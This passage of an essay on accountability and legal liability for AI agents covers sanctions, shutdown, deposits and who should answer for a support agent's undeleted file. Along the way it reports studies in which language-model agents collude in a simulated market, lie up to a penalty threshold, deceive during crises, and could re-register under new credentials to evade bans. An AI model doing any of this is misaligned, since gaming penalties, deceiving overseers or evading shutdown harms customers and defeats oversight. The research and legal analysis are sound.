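Leibo and colleagues describe four purposes of sanctions: deterring future breaches, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty AI out of operation, and reforming it so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Deterrence works only if the agent foresees the loss a sanction would impose and responds to it. Taking an agent out of operation or correcting it can work even if the agent has no preferences.

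| Measure | How it could prevent another breach | What the agent must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or lost deposit | The agent avoids the breach in order to avoid the loss | It must foresee the loss and respond to it |
| Shutdown | The agent no longer acts | It must not be able to restart elsewhere |
| Revoked credentials | The agent cannot reach the data | It must not be able to get new credentials |
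| Retraining or new instructions | The agent behaves differently in the same situation | It must respond to the change as intended |

Prison both punishes people and keeps them from committing more crimes outside. When the retailer revokes an agent's login, it prevents further violations through that login, but it may not punish the agent. Revocation is therefore a broad form of blocking, and like other blocking, it can't make an agent carry out its duties.

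Retraining is more promising for duties because it could make the agent more likely to delete the next copy. The vendor could train the model on tasks that count as complete only when the temporary files are gone, and the retailer could check the folder to see whether the training worked. The retailer usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, so it would have to persuade the vendor to do it or rely on new instructions.

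Some training methods give a model a low score for bad behaviour, which could be seen as punishment. But the low score changes the model's parameters directly, whether or not the model anticipates the score or prefers a high one. The change also affects only later sessions, because the process that left the file behind has ended.

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also separates sanctions from corrections. He describes accountability as a relationship in which a forum, such as a regulator or a manager, can ask for information, discuss it and impose a sanction. He insists that there is no accountability without a sanction, but he treats updates to the AI as a further step. The whole process, including the sanction, is meant to improve future behaviour.

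With a human employee, the same person receives the sanction and changes their behaviour. In Kun's account of AI, the forum questions a party responsible for the system, and sanctions can then lead to updates to the system. For example, a regulator could fine the retailer, and the retailer could then change the agent, which doesn't have to understand or fear the fine.

### Copies and new credentials

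Taking an agent out of operation works only if it stays out. Leibo and colleagues point out that people find it hard to escape a sanction because they cannot easily change their bodies or their social relationships. A sanctioned agent, however, could copy itself and obtain new credentials. They compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to avoid its debts and reopens under another name.

This poses little risk to the retailer with its own support agent, because the retailer controls the login and decides when to start a session. An online marketplace that admits other people's agents has a harder task. If it bans one for fraud, the same software could return the next morning with a new key and a clean record, with its owner paying only for a new registration.

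Leibo and colleagues outline two kinds of system to prevent this. In one, each agent has a permanent identity, which a registrar might tie to a verified human operator or to a deposit. The companies that run the underlying models would check the agent's credentials and consult a list of sanctioned agents before serving it. A sanctioned operator's new agents might start on probation, if the operator could register them at all.

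Under one approach, an agent can operate only as part of a network of recognised relationships, for example under a supervisor and within an organisation. When it causes harm, its supervisor may face extra monitoring and its organisation may lose reputation. New agents inherit the reputation of whoever created them, so a copy doesn't start with a clean record. This gives others a reason to watch the agent. But the supervisor may also be an AI agent, in which case it is again uncertain whether a sanction can influence it.

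Both systems depend on wide participation. An operator who runs a freely downloadable model on private computers doesn't need any model company's permission. Leibo and colleagues suggest that other businesses could still refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a fraudster needs only a few that don't check. The Chinese registry that He and colleagues describe could help, because one of its two bodies knows which agents share an owner and could in principle link a new agent to a banned one.

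### Fines in a simulated market

The most detailed test of penalties on language-model agents comes from Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*. They had agents run two competing firms in a simulated market with two products. In each round, both firms decided how much of each product to make. The price of a product then fell as total output rose, according to

P = α − Q/β

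where Q is the combined output of both firms, and α and β describe demand. With α = 100 and β = 2, for example, a total of 60 units would sell at 70 each. Economists call this a Cournot market, after the nineteenth-century economist who first described it.

The two firms had different production costs and could earn more by dividing the market, with each taking over one product. They could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and market shares. The agents kept notes on their plans from round to round, and their instructions were to maximise their firm's long-run profit.

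Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. In the third, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public results, and another imposed penalties. After a warning, a firm could lose 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for a round, with a minimum fine of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to a suspension, during which the firm produced nothing. Every round, each firm received a notice about its status, its penalties and how to recover.

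A fined firm could earn relief by improving for two rounds in a row. One condition was a market concentration of at most 0.65, using a standard measure that sums the squares of the firms' market shares. An equal split between two firms gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and a monopoly gives 1. A split of 80 to 20 gives 0.68, which would have been too high.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs in each condition. Each run was graded from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion) by comparison with what two independent competitors would have produced.

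| Result | No rule | Written ban | Penalties and notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, though with GPT-5 Mini the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties and notices lowered the grade in all six pairings. Profits also fell, which Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute to both weaker collusion and the fines themselves.

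### Deterrence or better instructions?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues interpret this result as deterrence. In their theory, a firm that cares only about profit will stop colluding if its expected penalties at least equal its gain from collusion. The failure of the written ban supports this interpretation, because the ban also prohibited dividing the market but carried no consequences.

However, besides announcing fines, the notices included advice for firms under review to "Diversify across commodities" and avoid lasting market division, and listed how many more clean rounds each firm needed. An agent could have followed this advice without weighing any loss. The written ban provided no such feedback, and it also included an instruction to maximise the firm's own profit. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of losing money from the effect of clear, repeated guidance.

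The experiment would need at least one more condition to separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the notices, in which firms received the same notices but lost no money. Another useful test would vary the size of the fine while keeping the wording the same, since Becker's theory predicts that larger fines produce more compliance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried different settings for fines and credits when they designed the system, but their main comparison uses a single set of penalties.

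The enforcement pattern also looks less like deterrence than the averages suggest, because the programs would rarely have had to act if the threat alone had been enough. They acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, or almost five fines per run. The first sanction came around the fifth round on average. Many firms therefore seem to have changed course after a warning or a fine, and some didn't change even then. In round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm faced a penalty rate of 100 percent, had paid $3,028.20 in total and had completed no clean rounds towards relief.

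Even if the agents were responding only to the fines, that response would depend on their instructions. They had been told to maximise profit, and the fines reduced it. In the terms of Feigenbaum and colleagues, the experimenters had written the utility function into the instructions. Such an instruction gives an agent something to lose, at least in the sense that a fine makes it do worse at its task. But the retailer's agent is told to trace a parcel, and a fine would not make that harder.

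The retailer could write a similar aim for its own agent, for example by telling the agent that it loses 50 points for every copy it leaves behind. The agent might well delete more copies. But the points would be another way of telling it how much the deletion matters. The instruction "delete the copy before you finish" might work equally well, and the retailer could try both to find out.

The simulated market also made penalties unusually easy to apply. The firms lasted from round to round and could see their earlier fines, and the programs could detect a breach from public figures within a few rounds. None of these conditions holds for Monday's agent. The models in the simulation were small, fast ones from 2025. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

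### Agents that exploit a penalty rule

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) examines this kind of gaming in simulated marketplaces. It tests rules that lower the reputation of language-model sellers when customers complain. Honest sellers receive some complaints too, so a rule called CARP tolerates a complaint rate slightly above what an honest seller would get. A calculating seller could lie as often as that limit allows.

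Let p_det be the chance that a lie leads to a complaint, p_false the chance that an honest sale does, and f the share of sales in which the seller lies. If the rule tolerates a rate of p_false × (1 + margin), the seller avoids any penalty as long as

f × p_det + (1 − f) × p_false ≤ p_false × (1 + margin)

so the highest safe share of lies is

f* = margin × p_false / (p_det − p_false)

If 80 percent of lies and 5 percent of honest sales lead to complaints, and the margin is one half, the seller could lie in about 3 percent of sales without penalty. On the study's measure of consumer harm, a seller that lied as often as it could without penalty would cause harm of 0.023 in the basic setting, and 0.125 if false complaints became four times as common.

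A language model instructed to exploit the limit did far worse at this than the formula allows. It lied 47 to 77 percent of the time, and its reputation collapsed. Consumer harm was 0.24 to 0.35 under CARP, and two established reputation rules did about as well. Harm rose to 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that penalised sellers only when complaints crossed an alarm threshold, because the seller could keep making sales between alarms.

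The paper describes this as robust deterrence, but the seller kept lying at a high rate. The penalty probably limited the harm by reducing the number of customers the seller could reach, which is closer to incapacitation than deterrence. The instructions to exploit the rule also make this a poor test of whether an agent would choose honesty to protect its reputation. It is better evidence that a penalty can limit damage even when the agent doesn't behave better in response.

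Other experiments use public-goods games, which are closer to the retailer's problem because the fault is a failure to act. Each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, so each can gain by free-riding (leaving the others to pay). In some versions, players can spend their own money to penalise those who contribute too little. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, become free-riders in public-goods games. Better reasoning might make an agent more responsive to a penalty it expects, but it might also help the agent notice when neglecting a duty would go unpunished.

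Penalties could also help correct the behavior of later versions of an agent, even if the original agent did not understand the threat. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training those later versions on the record of warnings, fines and recoveries.

### Giving an agent money to lose

Some researchers propose giving an agent money or requiring a deposit, so that it has something to lose. Leibo and colleagues take the idea from Roman law, under which a slave owner could set aside a fund, called a *peculium*, for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. In their modern version, an agent would need registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might cause.

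They also draw on maritime law. When a ship causes harm, its owner may be abroad or hidden behind several companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself. If nobody defends the ship and settles the claim, the court can order its sale. An AI agent could similarly have a registered title that gives it the right to do business, and a court could seize the title along with any money attached to it. Other possible sanctions include cutting off the agent's access to networks or closing its bank account when the money runs out.

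The strongest argument for this proposal is that an agent may have no owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be no person to sue. Money held in the agent's name would at least compensate the victim. Without such an arrangement, the only remedy might be to find the agent and shut it down.

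*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a more elaborate system in which agents operate as businesses on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. If an agent breaks the rules, the system confiscates part of its deposit ("slashing") and suspends its payments, with the aim of leaving it without capital. The paper illustrates the system with a design for international financial settlement, but a design doesn't show that deposits change how agents behave. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and Ruan works for the foundation behind the system, which relies on its own digital token.

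These proposals combine two benefits, compensation and deterrence. A deposit can compensate a victim whether or not the agent cares about losing it. Similarly, seizing a ship secures payment and gives the owner a reason to appear in court, though the ship itself can't be deterred. A deposit deters an agent only if the prospect of losing it changes what the agent does. The historical examples don't show that it would, because the Roman slave was a human being who could understand a threat and the ship couldn't respond to one.

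Suppose the retailer's agent had a deposit of $500, which would go to the customer if the copy was still in the folder at 10:20 on Tuesday. If the retailer had supplied the money and could recover whatever was left, the retailer would bear the loss. It might then set a timer or assign someone to check the folder, in which case the deposit would have worked by influencing people at the retailer rather than the agent.

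An agent that did act to protect its own money might delete copies more reliably, or it might hide the ones it had missed. Ruan cites a simulated economy in which 31.4 percent of agents behaved deceptively during crises, although nobody had set a reward for deception. These agents gained wealth 234 percent faster than honest ones. Ruan plausibly blames the lack of institutions to enforce the rules, but the result also suggests that giving agents wealth to protect could make their reports less reliable. A retailer that used such deposits would have even more reason to do its own check of the folder.

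A limited fund can also be too small to cover the customer's loss, and someone must then decide whether the owner pays the rest. Leibo and colleagues would let institutions consider whether an agent has enough money to pay for the damage it causes before giving it an independent identity. This is harder to judge for a general-purpose agent, whose possible mistakes range from losing a parcel to exposing a whole customer database.

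### Lampson's rule and the person behind the agent

Lampson advises accepting risky inputs only from parties one can punish. This implies that such parties can have fairly broad access, because someone can deal with their misconduct later, and that access control has to keep out everyone else.

If no one can punish an AI agent, the rule seems to imply that a company should always block it. That would make agents useless, and blocking cannot make an agent carry out its duties. Confining the agent is less drastic. Lampson suggests visiting unaccountable websites on a separate machine that holds nothing important and can be reset if something goes wrong. Similarly, the retailer could test a new agent on invented customer records, but an agent needs real data to trace a real parcel.

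A better reply is that the rule concerns the party responsible for a request, which doesn't have to be the program that sends it. In Lampson's example of email with a pledged dollar, it is enough that the sender minds losing the dollar, even if the mail program doesn't. A request from the support agent can likewise count as a request from the retailer or its manager, who can be fined, sued or dismissed. The rule would then exclude only agents with no such party responsible for them.

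The reply works only if that party can influence what the agent does. The manager doesn't choose the agent's individual tool calls the way a burglar chooses to pick a lock. Leibo and colleagues warn that an owner may escape liability by arguing that it neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. But a penalty could still lead the people behind the agent to test it, limit its access, choose a better vendor or refuse to use it for some tasks. They need enough influence to make a breach less likely, but not enough to rule one out.

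A sanction may work more easily for a missed deletion than for a harmful action that takes a fraction of a second, because the manager or the retailer has almost a day after the agent stops running to check the folder. If either of them expects to suffer for a file that is still there on Tuesday morning, they have a reason to delete it, even though the agent no longer exists.

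## Arguments for making the operator, the deploying organisation or the developer answer

The manager, the retailer and the vendor can each do something to prevent a missed deletion, so penalising any of them might prevent some breaches. Kolt (2026) writes in *Governing AI Agents* that liability for unsafe agents should both compensate the people they harm and make those who build and run them more careful. The party best able to take care is not always the one best able to pay compensation, so the choice of whom to hold liable depends partly on which aim matters more.

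### Four tests for choosing who answers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the loss from an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned this idea into a rule for courts. They offered it as an alternative to an American formula for negligence named after the judge Learned Hand, under which a party is negligent if

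B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the resulting loss. Suppose that the agent leaves one copy in 100 behind, that one leftover copy in 1,000 leaks, and that a leak costs the customer $5,000. The expected loss is then five cents per export. If checking the folder costs one cent per export, a retailer that doesn't check is negligent.

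A judge would rarely have such figures. Calabresi and Hirschoff propose that the court decide only which party was best placed to compare the costs and act on the result. That party would be strictly liable, meaning it would bear the loss even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to find the figures and choose the cheapest precaution.

If one party is better at comparing the costs and another is better at acting, the court has to weigh their advantages. This could easily happen with an AI agent, since the vendor may know how often its model skips an instruction while only the retailer can open the folder. Calabresi and Hirschoff also point out that a $100 safety device that prevents ten accidents of equal size costs only $10 per accident. A change to a model that thousands of companies use might therefore cost little for each missed deletion it prevents, even if the total cost to the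 vendor is high.

Knowledge of the risk matters too, because people cannot guard against a danger they had no reason to suspect. But a test of actual knowledge would reward a company for not looking for risks. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, prefer objective standards, which depend on what a reasonable person would have known and done. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so such rules could let people escape liability by using a program. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. If the retailer would be careless to let a clerk go home without anyone checking the folder, it is just as careless to skip that check with an agent.

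Another argument is that whoever gains from an activity should bear the losses it causes. In a survey of the economics of liability, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) imagine an activity that is worth 100 to the person doing it. Proper precautions cost 80, and the activity still causes harm of 30. If that person is liable only for carelessness, they take the precautions, keep 20 and carry on, although society loses 10 overall. If they must pay for all the harm, they would lose 10, so they stop. This favours strict liability for the retailer, which decides how many parcels its agents trace, and to some extent for the vendor, which earns money from their use. The argument applies less to the manager, whose salary is probably the same however many parcels the agents trace.

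The last test is who can pay. Kolt would choose among the parties by their ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it. A manager might be able to compensate one customer but could not cover the loss of a whole database. A wealthy company with no influence over the agent could compensate the customer without making the next breach less likely. For the deletion rule, the ability to prevent the failure should probably count most, since the rule exists to remove the copy before anyone suffers a loss.

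### One undeleted file with three possible causes

The retailer and the vendor gain from the agent and can pay for its failures, regardless of why the file is still there. The results of the other two tests depend on that reason.

| Cause | Who could have prevented it most cheaply? | Who knew, or should have known, of the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| The manager gave no instruction to delete | The manager in one session, the retailer across all sessions | The manager, if the retailer had explained the rule |
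| The retailer provided no scheduler to outlive the session | The retailer | The retailer, which knew when sessions end |
| The model omitted an instruction it had received | The retailer for its own folder, possibly the vendor for all its customers | The vendor from its tests, and the retailer once it has seen such failures |

Suppose first that the courier had collected the details before eleven and the manager never told the agent to delete the copy. One sentence from the manager would have been enough, so the manager seems to be the cheapest cost avoider, but the retailer could have put the same sentence in the agent's standard instructions once, for every manager and every session. The manager is a good choice to hold responsible only if the retailer had asked managers to give this instruction and told them that the agent makes copies.

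Now suppose that the courier needed the copy until the evening and the manager told the agent to delete it then. By the evening the agent's process had ended, and the retailer had no scheduler to start the deletion at a set time. The manager could have set a phone alarm, but managers would have to remember to do this for every export. The retailer knew that sessions end and could have solved the problem for every manager, so it should answer for the missed deletion.

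In the third case, the model received the instruction and the agent had time to carry it out, but the model never produced the deletion call. Only the vendor can change the model. Checking the folder would still have caught the failure in all three cases, so the retailer might be the cheapest cost avoider whatever the cause.

Whether that is true depends on how many companies have to make the same check. If 1,000 companies each spend $500 a year on checks, the total is $500,000. A $200,000 change to the model that made the checks unnecessary would save $300,000 in the first year. But the vendor probably can't make omissions impossible, so most companies would still need some checks and the saving would be smaller. This is a reason to make both the vendor and the companies answer for the third cause.

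### The operator and the moral crumple zone

The manager is closest to the task. They know which parcel the agent was tracing and when the courier finished with the copy, and they might be able to delete the file in less than a minute. Ayres and Balkin, discussing people who publish a language model's false statements about someone, expect users to take reasonable care with their prompts and check the results. They add that errors in some systems may one day be rare enough for users to rely on them without checking. By the same reasoning, a manager whose agent reports a deletion should check the folder for now, but might not have to with a more reliable agent.

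The manager may take the blame for a system that other people designed. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the system's reputation, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

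One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers blamed human error.

The operators made the accident worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began, but chose not to shut down the reactor to fix it. Elish argues that looking only at the operators hides the role of the designers, managers and regulators.

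A support manager could be in a similar position. Suppose each manager starts 200 sessions a day, has no list of the copies that agents make, and sees only the agents' own reports that they have deleted everything. The retailer could dismiss the manager after finding Monday's file and appear to have dealt with the problem, but the next manager would have the same workload and information.

The reply to Elish's objection is to make operators answer only for what they could control. Jenkins and colleagues say effective human oversight requires a person with the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow when something goes wrong. For the deletion rule, that person would need a login that can delete the file, a list of copies with their deadlines, permission to delete a copy even if the courier wants to keep it, and someone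 to call if the deletion fails.

If the retailer provides all of this and the manager ignores the list, blaming the manager is fair and might improve matters. A modest penalty, such as temporarily losing permission to start agents, would probably be enough. If any of the four is missing, the retailer should be held accountable, because it could have supplied what was missing. This also prevents the retailer from penalising managers instead of building a better system.

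### The deploying organisation and the ownership principle

Breaux and colleagues give a simple argument for making the retailer answer. In their model of company policies, every file, permission and duty has an owner who is solely accountable for managing it properly. The owner can delegate responsibility for a task while remaining accountable for the resource.

Breaux and colleagues illustrate delegation with a chief security officer who has to keep a company's information secure. The officer asks a manager to make internal communications confidential, and the manager asks the administrator of a mail server to encrypt its connections. The officer and the manager each know what the next person must achieve but may not know how to do it. The administrator does the work, but the officer is still accountable for the original goal and cannot discharge that responsibility just by showing that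 they delegated it.

The principle also covers software. If a policy places a requirement on a system, the system's owner has a duty to make sure it complies, and a new owner takes over that duty along with the system. The rule that the support agent must delete the copy is therefore a duty of whoever owns the agent, so the rule can apply to the agent without anyone treating the agent as responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Since an AI agent cannot owe a duty, someone else must take it on.

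Under the same analysis, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that a deploying organisation that can configure, constrain and terminate an agent probably has enough control over it.

The ownership principle works best inside one company. In the retailer's case, the retailer owns the copy and the set-up that made it, but the vendor owns the model. The principle makes the retailer accountable for the file but doesn't settle whether the vendor should also be accountable for the model.

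The retailer can test an agent before using it, limit what it exports and check the folder without knowing what the model's training data contained or why the model skipped a deletion on Monday after performing hundreds of others. Employers cannot read their workers' minds, yet American agency law makes them liable for carelessness in selecting, training and supervising the people who work for them. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for organisations that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

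This reply is weaker if the retailer rents a complete service and cannot change or interrupt the agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* avoids the difficulty by assuming that the party behind the agent has enough control to be liable for its acts. Kolt warns against making liability depend on the control a party actually exercises, because companies could then escape liability by supervising their agents less. A better basis for liability would be the control the retailer could reasonably have had, including its choice to rent a service it could not supervise.

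### The developer and faults that recur everywhere

If the model tends to drop instructions, the vendor can reduce the problem for every customer at once. The vendor can also see a pattern that no single customer could. A retailer might blame one missed deletion on bad luck, but a vendor with reports from 300 companies would know that the model needs fixing.

Ayres and Balkin would hold the designers of AI systems to duties of this kind. When discussing false and damaging statements, they say designers must test thoroughly, warn users about particular risks and keep updating their systems as problems emerge. A warning does not excuse a careless design, so the vendor couldn't protect itself just by writing in its manual that agents sometimes forget to delete files.

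Developers may also influence an agent in ways that its users cannot see. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour shops that share revenue with its developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no proper category for them. A vendor might similarly instruct its agents to finish in as few steps as possible, which could make them more likely to skip a deletion.

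Scholars disagree about how much the law has to change to reach developers. Lee would rework the duties of loyalty in agency law. Maarten Herbosch thinks targeted changes to existing accident law are enough, such as treating poor training data as a manufacturing defect. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl expect more from engineering, and want agents to present their plan before they act and explain their behaviour afterwards, so that users can catch mistakes. If the agent had presented a plan for Monday's task that contained an export but no deletion, the manager could have noticed the omission at 10:20.

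The main difficulty with making the developer answer is that it does not see each use. It doesn't know about the retailer's 24-hour rule, the transfer folder or the end of the session at eleven. If it had to pay for every missed duty, it would in effect be insuring customers against their own poor arrangements. It might then raise prices for everyone, including careful customers, or stop selling agents for sensitive work. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that many manufacturers facing very high premiums for product liability insurance left the market. Kolt similarly worries that if specialised agents are held to a higher standard of care, large developers might avoid building them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents could be less safe.

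A narrower liability would meet much of this objection. The vendor could be liable when the model's input contained the instruction, the agent had the permission and time to follow it, and the model still produced no call. The vendor can measure how often this happens by testing the model on invented tasks, without seeing any customer's folder. It would not be liable if nobody gave the instruction or the retailer shut down the process.

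*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes legal duties for AI agents themselves. Developers would design agents for high-stakes work to refuse illegal actions, even if their users wanted them. Such a duty could give courts a standard for judging the vendor's design, but it would not settle who should pay when the agent fails to delete a file, since the agent has no assets.

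### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The three causes above each involve something a person or company could have done better. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can fail without any such fault. He thought people could fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they knew enough about its behaviour and had enough control over it. When a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, its maker and its operator may both be unable to predict it, so blaming either would be unjust. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

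The third cause comes close to such a case. Suppose the manager gave a clear instruction, the retailer had tested the agent, and the vendor had trained the model carefully. The agent deleted every copy in a thousand tests but didn't on Monday, and none of the three could have predicted that omission.

One reply is that they did not need to predict the particular failure, because anyone who runs thousands of sessions can foresee that some will go wrong. Ayres and Balkin include the choice to use AI at all among the choices that the law should regulate. The retailer chose to rely on an agent for a duty with a deadline, so it can fairly be held responsible for not planning for an occasional omission.

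This reply requires the general kind of failure to be foreseeable. Agency law usually limits liability to foreseeable harm, but Kolt is less sure than Ayres and Balkin that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. Such an agent might cause a kind of harm that nobody had imagined. The disagreement hardly matters for missed deletions, because skipping a step is one of an agent's most predictable failures.

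Another reply separates liability from blame. Under the rule Calabresi and Hirschoff propose, the retailer could owe the customer money without having done anything wrong, because it was best placed to reduce the risk. There might be nobody to blame, but the customer would still receive compensation and the retailer would still have a reason to improve. This doesn't answer Matthias's moral point, and someone who thinks every serious harm calls for a culpable person will find it unsatisfying.

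Some scholars suspect that companies benefit from the idea of a gap. Kolt cites the long-standing worry that people will excuse themselves by blaming the computer and pointing to an agent's autonomy. Desai and Riedl warn in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) that the more independent agency people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can avoid this mistake and still let courts treat some of an agent's behaviour as intentional for particular legal purposes. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the law could still attribute the behaviour to developers, deployers, integrators or users without making the AI a legal person. Ayres and Balkin would also have the law ascribe intentions to programs where a rule requires intent, although they deny that programs have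 any. Either approach matters more for deception or copying than for a file the agent failed to delete, where the customer's complaint is the same whether or not the agent meant to leave it.

The gap is hardest to close when nobody is answerable for the agent. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reports Shruti Rajagopalan's argument that for two thousand years the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations and rivers, through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, punished and replaced. Some AI agents have no identifiable human in that position. Leibo and colleagues add that an agent may use open-source code from contributors around the world, which makes it difficult to trace liability to any of them. The retailer's agent is an easier case because both companies and the manager can be found.

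### Sharing the loss

Several parties often contribute to one failure, which Kolt discusses as the "many hands problem". The manager might have given a vague instruction, the model might have failed to follow it when a better one would have, and the company might never have checked its folders. Kolt cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten, who argues that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control over an autonomous system. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a stricter proposal by Anat Lior, who would make those behind an agent liable without proof of carelessness. Lior accepts that one agent may have several principals, such as a developer and a deployer, who are jointly liable.

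Joint liability usually means the injured person can claim the whole loss from any of the responsible parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. Suppose a leaked address costs the customer $5,000, and the retailer's share is 60 percent and the vendor's 40 percent. The customer could collect $5,000 from the retailer, which could then recover $2,000 from the vendor. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the retailer would lose that $2,000, whereas the customer would lose it if each party were liable only for its own share.

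This arrangement suits agents because the customer has no access to the logs and cannot tell whether the retailer's set-up or the vendor's model was at fault. The two companies can work that out much more easily.

Sharing liability can also weaken each party's reason to take care. Suppose that leftover copies cost customers $5,000 a year, and that a $4,000 precaution would prevent the whole loss. The precaution is worth buying, but it would save the retailer only $3,000 and the vendor only $2,000, so neither would buy it unless they agreed to split the cost.

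A vendor and its customers might also each wait for the other to act. Calabresi and Hirschoff describe a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50. If the law denies compensation to victims who could have protected themselves, the injurer may leave the victim to spend the $50. Preventing the accident then costs $45 more than necessary. A vendor that expects its customers to check their folders might likewise neglect a cheap improvement to its model.

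### Moving the loss by contract and insurance

The retailer and the vendor can settle much of this in advance by contract. The contract might require the agent to follow deletion instructions at a stated rate in agreed tests. It might also include an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to repay what the retailer has to pay customers when the model omits an instruction. The indemnity moves the loss to the party that can change the model, even if the law initially places it on the retailer. In the example of the $4,000 precaution, the retailer could agree to pay $2,500 and the vendor $1,500, which would leave both better off.

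Such bargains depend on how easily the parties can negotiate. A large retailer may get the terms it wants, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Providers of AI services often use these terms to cap their liability, so a contract can move the loss away from the party best able to prevent it. The customer whose address is in the folder takes no part in the negotiation. The companies can agree on who finally pays, but their agreement should not reduce what the customer can recover.

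A cap can also reduce the vendor's care. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that strict liability produces the right amount of care only if the liable party pays for the full harm. A vendor whose payments stop at $10,000 has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss above that amount. A negligence rule is less sensitive to this problem. A vendor that takes proper care pays nothing under it, so even a reduced payment can make care worthwhile if it exceeds the cost of the precautions.

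Insurance makes the customer more likely to receive compensation and spreads a rare but large loss over many companies. But a retailer whose insurer pays for everything has less reason to look in the folder. A penalty that an insurer covers in full leaves the retailer no worse off unless its premium rises.

Insurers can restore some of the pressure by making the retailer pay the first part of each loss, charging more after a failure, or refusing to cover companies that take no precautions. To set a fair price, an insurer would need to know how often agents miss their duties, and there is little evidence on this so far. It could begin with a simple condition, such as covering leaks from leftover copies only if the retailer checks its transfer folder every day and keeps the results.

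## How the law now assigns an agent's failures

Contracts and insurance can only shift a loss that the law has already assigned to somebody, and the law mostly assigns losses through rules that are older than AI agents. A customer harmed by the leftover copy might rely on negligence, vicarious liability, product liability, a statutory duty placed on a particular party, or a rule that attributes an automated system's acts to its user. These grounds support claims against different defendants, and some are much better suited than others to a failure to act.

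### Acts and statements of an automated system

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every U.S. state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program used to start an action or answer a message without human review. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody at either company knows about it. If the retailer's agent accepts a courier's offer of a $40 special delivery, the courier has to show that the acceptance came from the retailer's agent, but not that a manager approved it.

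This route can hold the deploying organisation responsible for an agent's messages and agreements. It does little for a missed deletion, because there is no message to attribute to the organisation. The customer would have a stronger claim if the retailer's terms of sale had promised to delete exported copies within 24 hours. The retailer would then have broken its own promise, whatever the agent's part in the failure, though the customer would still need to show a loss to recover more than a token sum.

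*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a false statement by the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a refund.

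Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, with the rest for interest and fees.

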